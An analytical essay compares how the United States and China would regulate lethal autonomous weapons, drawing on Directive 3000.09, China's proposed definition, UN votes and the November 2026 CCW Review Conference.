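Human Rights Watch has paid far more attention to the United States than to China, including two reviews of Directive 3000.09. The most likely explanation is that the Pentagon has published a policy that outsiders can analyse line by line, and China has not. The campaigners may also have wanted to avoid antagonising a major military power whose support they hoped to win. In 2020 Human Rights Watch singled out Russia and the United States for firmly rejecting a new treaty, whereas China at least said that it wanted one. There is no direct evidence, however, that this influenced what the campaigners wrote.

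The rules of the UN talks explain less. Russia has agreed to let non-governmental organisations take part only if they make no accusations against states, according to a transcript of the March 2026 session in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Russia repeated the condition when the talks resumed at the end of August. The condition may discourage criticism in the meeting room, but it protects the United States as much as China and does not apply to reports campaigners publish elsewhere.

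The campaigners' relative silence does not mean they approve of China's proposal, which falls well short of the prohibitions Human Rights Watch wants. Those prohibitions would apply whether or not a weapon can learn or kills indiscriminately. Human Rights Watch does not say in its survey that the proposal falls short, but this follows from its general criteria.

### What scholars object to

Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military, argued within days of the 2018 announcement that a ban on weapons with the five characteristics might be merely symbolic. She added that it could even implicitly legitimise the weapons it left out, including fully autonomous ones that can distinguish between targets or have a failsafe. She saw "strategic ambiguity" in China's position, which let it side with supporters of a ban while keeping its own options open. She also suggested that China might want to pressure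 the United States and other democracies, whose governments are more sensitive to public opinion on the issue.

Part of her evidence is a 2011 dictionary of Chinese military terms, which defines an "artificial intelligence weapon" as one that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. The definition doesn't require the weapon to be unstoppable or indiscriminate, so the Chinese military had a much broader concept than the one China's diplomats presented in Geneva. This doesn't prove bad faith, because the diplomats were describing what a treaty should cover rather than a kind of technology, as the dictionary was.

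Bode and colleagues agree that the definition sets an "extremely high threshold", and object that it ignores problematic weapons with lower levels of autonomy. They also doubt that China's motives are mainly humanitarian. In their account, China worries most that more technologically advanced states could use such weapons to start wars or pursue hegemony, and a ban might restrain its adversaries. China's public statements fit this explanation. The South China Morning Post reported that at the CCW's review conference in December 2021, ambassador Li Song urged great powers especially to show restraint and opposed using AI to seek absolute military superiority. States often accept arms control because it also limits their rivals, so a self-interested motive does not make a proposal worthless. Bode and colleagues make a more damaging observation from the UN talks they attended, where they saw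 no clear sense of urgency in the Chinese delegation about getting a treaty.

Kania's explanation assumes a fairly deliberate strategy. In *Weaponised Artificial Intelligence and Chinese Practices of Human–Machine Interaction*, Qiao-Franco and Bode (2023) instead describe Chinese diplomats, soldiers, scientists and businesses pulling the country's position in different directions. In their account, the narrow definition is partly a way to support a ban without giving up uses of AI that China considers beneficial. Outsiders would find it hard to tell which explanation is right, because China would support a treaty that constrains very little under either.

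The most recent critique is *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* (2026) by Gerald Mako, a research affiliate at Cambridge University. It was published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, the American military academy. Mako reads the definition as covering only weapons that have all five characteristics, and calls the result a "remarkably narrow line". Permitted weapons could still fail to distinguish civilians from fighters, or behave unpredictably in cluttered surroundings. If one struck the wrong people, it would also be hard to establish who was responsible, because humans might do little more than supervise.

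Mako also describes China as a supporter of "Meaningful Human Control", which is misleading because China rejected the phrase in 2016 and its 2022 paper refers only to "human control". But the point about responsibility is good. In *Opportunities and Challenges Posed to International Peace and Security*, a 2025 submission to the UN by its Ministry of Foreign Affairs, China insisted that humans must always bear final responsibility, but did not specify whether that meant the commander, the operator or the designer.

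### China's reply

China has consistently argued that a definition must come first. In 2022 it wrote that the underlying technology has both civilian and military uses, so the broader the discussion, the more states will disagree and the less likely they are to achieve anything. It also wrote that a weapon can be autonomous at some stages of an attack, such as observation, without causing indiscriminate harm, so general prohibitions might weaken countries' legitimate defences and interfere with peaceful uses of the technology.

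This argument has some merit, since the blinding laser protocol succeeded with a narrow definition that did not cover other military lasers. But a narrow ban is useful if it covers a weapon that somebody is likely to build. An army might well want a laser that blinds enemy soldiers, but few commanders would want a weapon that they cannot stop and that kills their own side as readily as the enemy.

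Chinese delegates dispute that the definition is narrow. In interviews quoted in the online post *China's position on autonomous weapons*, they said that rapid progress could soon produce weapons with no human oversight, especially in advanced countries such as the United States. This is a reasonable answer to anyone who considers full autonomy far-fetched, but it does not justify requiring that a weapon also be indiscriminate and impossible to stop before a treaty prohibits it.

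China's better defence is that it also proposes rules for other weapons. Under the 2022 paper, acceptable weapons must comply with humanitarian law, and the people who develop and use them must be trained. People must also be able to suspend a weapon "at any time". If China applied this strictly, it would rule out many weapons that lose contact with their operators. But the paper lets each country choose its own measures and how to implement them. China's 2016 objection to national weapon reviews therefore applies to its own plan for acceptable weapons.

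China still says it supports a treaty, but with a condition. In October 2025, the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by Chinese Delegation at the Thematic Debate on Conventional Weapons* (2025) backed negotiations on a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature", and called for prior consensus on a working characterisation and the scope of regulation. China's *Working paper* (2025), issued the following month, was vaguer. In it, China called the CCW the most appropriate forum, asked for a balance between military security and humanitarian concerns, and hoped for substantive progress "as soon as possible". The paper did not repeat the five characteristics or mention a binding instrument on LAWS, and much of it was about clearing landmines.

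The condition has become harder to use as a reason for delay. In September 2026 the chair of the United Nations expert group explained a working characterisation based on what a weapon can do. It covers any weapon that is given a category of targets and itself determines which objects in that category to engage. This is far broader than the definition China proposed in 2018. States could still change the working text in negotiations, but they now have a common starting point.

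China's most sweeping recent statement came from its defence ministry. Spokesman Jiang Bin said in March that all relevant weapon systems must be under human control, according to *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026), a report by the state news agency Xinhua. He was responding to a question about the American military's demand for unrestricted use of AI, and warned against "giving algorithms the power to determine life and death". Taken literally, the requirement for human control would rule out far more than weapons with the five characteristics. But Jiang did not define "relevant" or "control", and a spokesman's remark doesn't bind the Chinese armed forces.

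### What is known of China's military rules

China does not appear to have published an equivalent of Directive 3000.09. Bode and colleagues found no public Chinese law or other measure banning the development of autonomous weapons, and little information about whether the military was working on such a measure. China has issued several sets of ethical principles for civilian AI, but Bode and colleagues could not tell whether the armed forces would adopt similar restraints. As a party to the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, China must review the legality of new weapons, but Mako notes that it reveals very little about how it does so.

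The Tsinghua glossary, which offers some clues about how Chinese experts think, defines meaningful human control as a person confirming the critical steps, including verifying the target and approving the strike. A weapon that met this standard would not be autonomous by the ICRC's definition. CISS states that meaningful human control "is not an official military term" and presents the definition as the compilers' own understanding.

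The Chinese military's command culture is a practical reason to expect it to keep its weapons under control. Kania argued in 2018 that the military is highly centralised and reluctant to give even human subordinates much freedom, let alone machines. She thought it would probably accept people supervising a weapon instead of directing it, but would want to be sure it could control the weapon. Her judgement was based on institutional habits, and the military's incentives may change as the technology improves.

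Chinese weapons are becoming more capable. Kania (2020), in *"AI Weapons" in Chinese Military Innovation*, described significant investment in robotics and swarming but cautioned that it was hard to judge how sophisticated the results were. By 2023, Chinese loitering munitions such as the CH-901 could reportedly fly autonomously and identify and locate targets. Those reports do not establish whether a person must approve each strike, and no published Chinese rule requires such approval.

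## Whether the two countries differ in substance

The United States has published detailed rules for approving autonomous weapons but doesn't want a treaty that bans any of them. China says it would accept a ban but has published no comparable rules for its own forces. Whether they disagree about weapons or only about diplomacy depends on which weapons each standard would prohibit.

### The case for a real difference

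The Pentagon wrote Directive 3000.09 and can rewrite it, as Trump ordered it to do in June 2026. If the United States and China joined a binding protocol, neither could change its terms alone, and other parties could accuse either of breaking international law. By calling some autonomous weapons "unacceptable", China also accepts that they need a ban of their own. The United States rejects that principle and holds that the general law of war is enough.

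As written, China's 2022 paper is stricter than American policy on one point. It requires that people be able to suspend an "acceptable" weapon at any time, while American officials may approve a weapon that nobody supervises.

On domestic rules, the comparison favours the United States. The directive names the officials who must approve a weapon and lists what they must check, so a senator or a campaigner can hold the Pentagon to a particular clause. Nobody outside China can do the same with the Chinese armed forces. Someone could reasonably prefer the American standard if they care mostly about how armies approve weapons today, or the Chinese one if they care mostly about future international law.

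### The case for a shared preference for flexibility

Neither standard excludes autonomous weapons that target people, although the ICRC and Human Rights Watch both want to prohibit them. Both standards also let governments decide for themselves how much human involvement is enough. Pentagon officials judge what is "appropriate", and China would let each state choose its own measures for acceptable weapons.

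The two countries' treaty records fit this view. Both have joined the CCW's narrow ban on blinding lasers but stayed out of the much broader 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, the closest precedent for banning weapons that their victims set off.

Both countries also declined to sign a nonbinding declaration emphasising human control at a summit on military AI in A Coruña, Spain, as BTW Media reported. That is awkward for the United States, which says it prefers nonbinding agreements, and for China, whose defence ministry says that humans must control all relevant weapons. But only 35 of the 85 governments taking part signed, so the two were not unusual in refusing. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, published by the Canadian think tank CIGI, describes both powers as abandoning efforts to prevent the worst outcomes of AI warfare. This is probably too strong for China,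 which still says it wants a treaty.

### One drone under three standards

Suppose an army has a drone that searches an area for two hours and attacks people who match a target profile. An operator can recall it, and its software does not change during use. The table applies the published standards to this drone and to three variants that each change one feature. The results are inferences from the texts, not official rulings. The Chinese column assumes that China would ban a weapon only if it had all five characteristics.

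| Drone | United States | China | ICRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original: attacks people, recallable | Possible after senior review | Not banned; acceptable if it stays under human control and can obey the law of war | Prohibited |
| Attacks only radar vehicles | Possible after senior review | Not banned; easier to accept | Allowed within strict limits |
| No recall | Doubtful, but not expressly banned | Not banned, but not acceptable either | Prohibited |
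| Keeps learning in use | Possible after senior review, but hard to test | Not banned; acceptable only if people keep control | Prohibited, probably on two grounds |

The American directive requires senior review of the original drone, and officials would have to decide whether a commander who sets the area and the time exercises enough judgment. China's proposal would keep the drone out of the banned class because it has a recall command. The drone would count as acceptable, though, only if it could tell fighters from civilians, which a target profile may not allow. The ICRC would prohibit the drone however good its sensors were.

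If the drone attacks only radar vehicles, the ICRC's answer changes completely. Military radars are among the targets it would allow, so an army could use the drone within the ICRC's limits on time, place and supervision. The American answer hardly changes, because a drone that searches for radars fits none of the exemptions from senior review.

The two national standards differ most clearly when the drone has no recall command. The American directive requires a weapon to finish its attack within the time and area the commander chose, which a drone that shuts itself down after two hours might do. The directive also calls for procedures to deactivate the system, so officials might well reject this drone, but that would be at their discretion. The drone would not meet China's definition of an acceptable weapon, because nobody could suspend it. But it also lacks two of the characteristics of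 an unacceptable weapon, so it fits neither of China's two classes.

A drone that keeps learning is a problem for the American review because officials can assess only the version they have tested. The drone would meet China's fifth characteristic if it expanded its abilities beyond what people expected, but China's ban still would not cover it because it has a recall command. The ICRC would probably consider it too unpredictable, and would also object that it targets people.

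Only a drone with all five characteristics would fall clearly within China's ban, and the Pentagon could not field that drone under its own directive either, which requires users to follow the law of war and keep the weapon within a set time and area. A treaty would make the prohibition harder to abandon, but it would prohibit almost nothing that US policy now allows.

### How the two countries have voted

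The UN General Assembly adopted resolutions on autonomous weapons in 2023, 2024 and 2025, each after a vote in its First Committee, which deals with disarmament. The committee totals below come from Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly*, *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* and *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. The two countries' votes still need checking against the UN's roll calls, and their 2026 votes are unconfirmed.

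| Year | For | Against | Abstained | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164 | 5 | 8 | For | Abstained |
| 2024 | 161 | 3 | 13 | For | For |
| 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 | Against | Abstained |

The resolutions differed from year to year. In 2023 states stressed an "urgent need" to address the concerns that the weapons raise, and in 2024 they opened talks in New York to all countries. In 2025 they called on the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations.

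The American switch in 2025 therefore came after the request had moved closer to treaty talks, but also after a change of president. The United States also went from yes in 2024 to no in 2025 on a separate resolution about military AI, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. China was not among the five countries that voted against that resolution.

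Neither country's standard changed during this period. The directive dates from January 2023 and China's fullest proposal from 2022, so the votes are better evidence of each government's attitude to the UN process than of its views on human control. They suggest the United States has become more hostile to that process than China. But if China abstained in 2025, it also withheld support from a call to finish the groundwork for the kind of treaty it says it wants.

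### The Review Conference of November 2026

The CCW's parties had a chance to start negotiations at their Review Conference in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026. A coalition of 50 states wanted an expert group to spend 25 days in 2027 negotiating a draft protocol, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026), a summary of reporting by the Guardian. The United States arrived with its proposal for five years of work on a nonbinding instrument. The same summary says the United States largely preferred to let individual states impose their own controls.

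China's position is harder to establish. Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026) cites the Guardian as listing China among the states that expressed "support or willingness" for a new protocol. This would be the best recent evidence that China and the United States want different things, but it is weak, because the phrase covers a group that includes European states, China and Iran, and could mean anything from active support to a promise not to object. The same account says France and Germany resisted a new law, although both had joined the coalition's call for negotiations a month earlier.

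China does not appear to have confirmed the report. The report is consistent with China's October 2025 statement that it would back negotiations on a binding instrument "when the conditions are mature". China may well have been ready to accept a protocol, but there is little sign that it pushed for one.

Løvold, who writes for a newsletter published by the advocacy group Lex International, described how the proposal was scaled back. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. By Thursday evening, delegates had put all its operative parts in square brackets, which mark disputed text. During the last night, the "protocol" became an "instrument" with binding and non-binding elements. A draft at about two in the morning still contained the words "negotiate" and "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both, and an hour and a half later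 they had been removed.

The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" by 2028, and left its legal status open. This is a small advance on the 2023 mandate, which asked experts to formulate only "a set of elements of an instrument", as quoted in Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). The conference's president said the next phase would specify which weapons to prohibit and which to regulate, according to *各國同意兩年內制定監管致命自主武器協議* (2026), a report by the Russian state media outlet Sputnik. China's 2022 paper divides weapons in a similar way. The ICRC and the campaigners do too, but they would prohibit far more weapons.

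Accounts differ on who blocked negotiations. Stanciuc (2026), in *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'*, names only Russia, as does the headline of Euronews' *Russia stalls UN bid to regulate AI 'killer robots' as deadline looms* (2026). Løvold blames Russia and the United States, and CNA's *States agree to UN talks aiming to regulate 'killer robots' by 2028* (2026) adds Israel. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, says that activists accused both Russia and the United States, but that advocacy groups complained of obstruction "largely by Russia".

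Most of these accounts are compatible. Russia seems to have forced the last cuts alone, and diplomats told the Guardian that the Americans, unlike the Russians, were looking for a text everyone could accept. But the majority had already given up the guarantee of a binding protocol to try to win over both countries. The United States helped to weaken the proposal but did not need to cast the final veto. Its working paper suggests that it would have resisted a binding mandate even if Russia had given way.

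The campaigners were disappointed with the result, which Stop Killer Robots called a "watered-down mandate". Its executive director, Nicole van Rooijen, said that delaying a binding instrument puts civilians at risk. Verity Coyle of Human Rights Watch said that the conference had failed to produce the urgent action that such fast-moving technology requires. Human Rights Watch had warned in *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), published before the talks, that failure would leave civilians "dangerously exposed". Its senior arms adviser, Bonnie Docherty, criticised the United States directly, dismissing the American five-year plan and saying that countries can negotiate a treaty within 15 months. The reported reactions contain no criticism of China by name.

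The ICRC issued its statement on 18 November, before the result, and warned states in general to act now. It does not appear to have commented publicly on the final mandate.

### What Trump and Xi reportedly agreed

Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in Shenzhen on 19 November, during the Geneva conference. The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to a Reuters report published by AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The American delegation in Geneva also mentioned that the leaders had discussed human control, but remained reluctant to accept a binding treaty.

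Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) says that China does not appear to have confirmed Bessent's account and that neither government has explained how the understanding would work. China's state broadcaster, CCTV, has however reported two earlier agreements. Its *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) says that the countries' leaders affirmed in November 2024 that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons, and that the two sides agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents.

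Even if China confirmed the Shenzhen understanding, it might change very little. Bessent said it meant that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. An army could use all four drones in the example and still comply, because a commander would launch each of them. *US and China urged to address military AI as global rules stall* (Yang, 2026) reported remarks that Robin Geiss, who heads the UN's disarmament research institute, made in Beijing in the summer of 2026. He said that countries broadly agree on keeping human control over the use of force, but that a global convention on military AI was unrealistic for now. Governments can easily endorse human control while they remain free to decide what it means.

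### What the answer turns on

Going by the published texts, the United States and China would allow much the same weapons, so the case that they share a preference is stronger than the case that they differ. Two things could change that judgment.

One test of whether the two countries differ in substance is whether either standard rules out a weapon that its own country wants. The American directive can delay a weapon or force engineers to redesign it, but officials can approve any kind of weapon that meets its requirements. China's proposed ban would probably not restrict its own armed forces, because they are unlikely to want a weapon with all five characteristics. China's rule that people must be able to suspend a weapon at any time could restrict them severely. Enemy jamming can cut the link to a drone, and armies want autonomy partly so that drones can carry on without that link. If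 China accepted the rule in a treaty and applied it strictly, it would give up weapons that other armies are likely to keep. So far, China has proposed to let each country decide how to implement the rule.

The other question is whether a binding ban matters when it covers almost nothing. It might, because states can build on a weak treaty. The CCW's 1980 protocol on landmines was weak, and its parties tightened it in 1996. But widening a protocol on autonomous weapons would probably also require consensus among its parties, so either China or the United States could block the change if it had joined. A narrow ban might also make the weapons outside it look legitimate, as Kania warned in 2018. With landmines, the states that wanted a complete ban eventually negotiated one outside the CCW, and neither the United States nor China has joined it.
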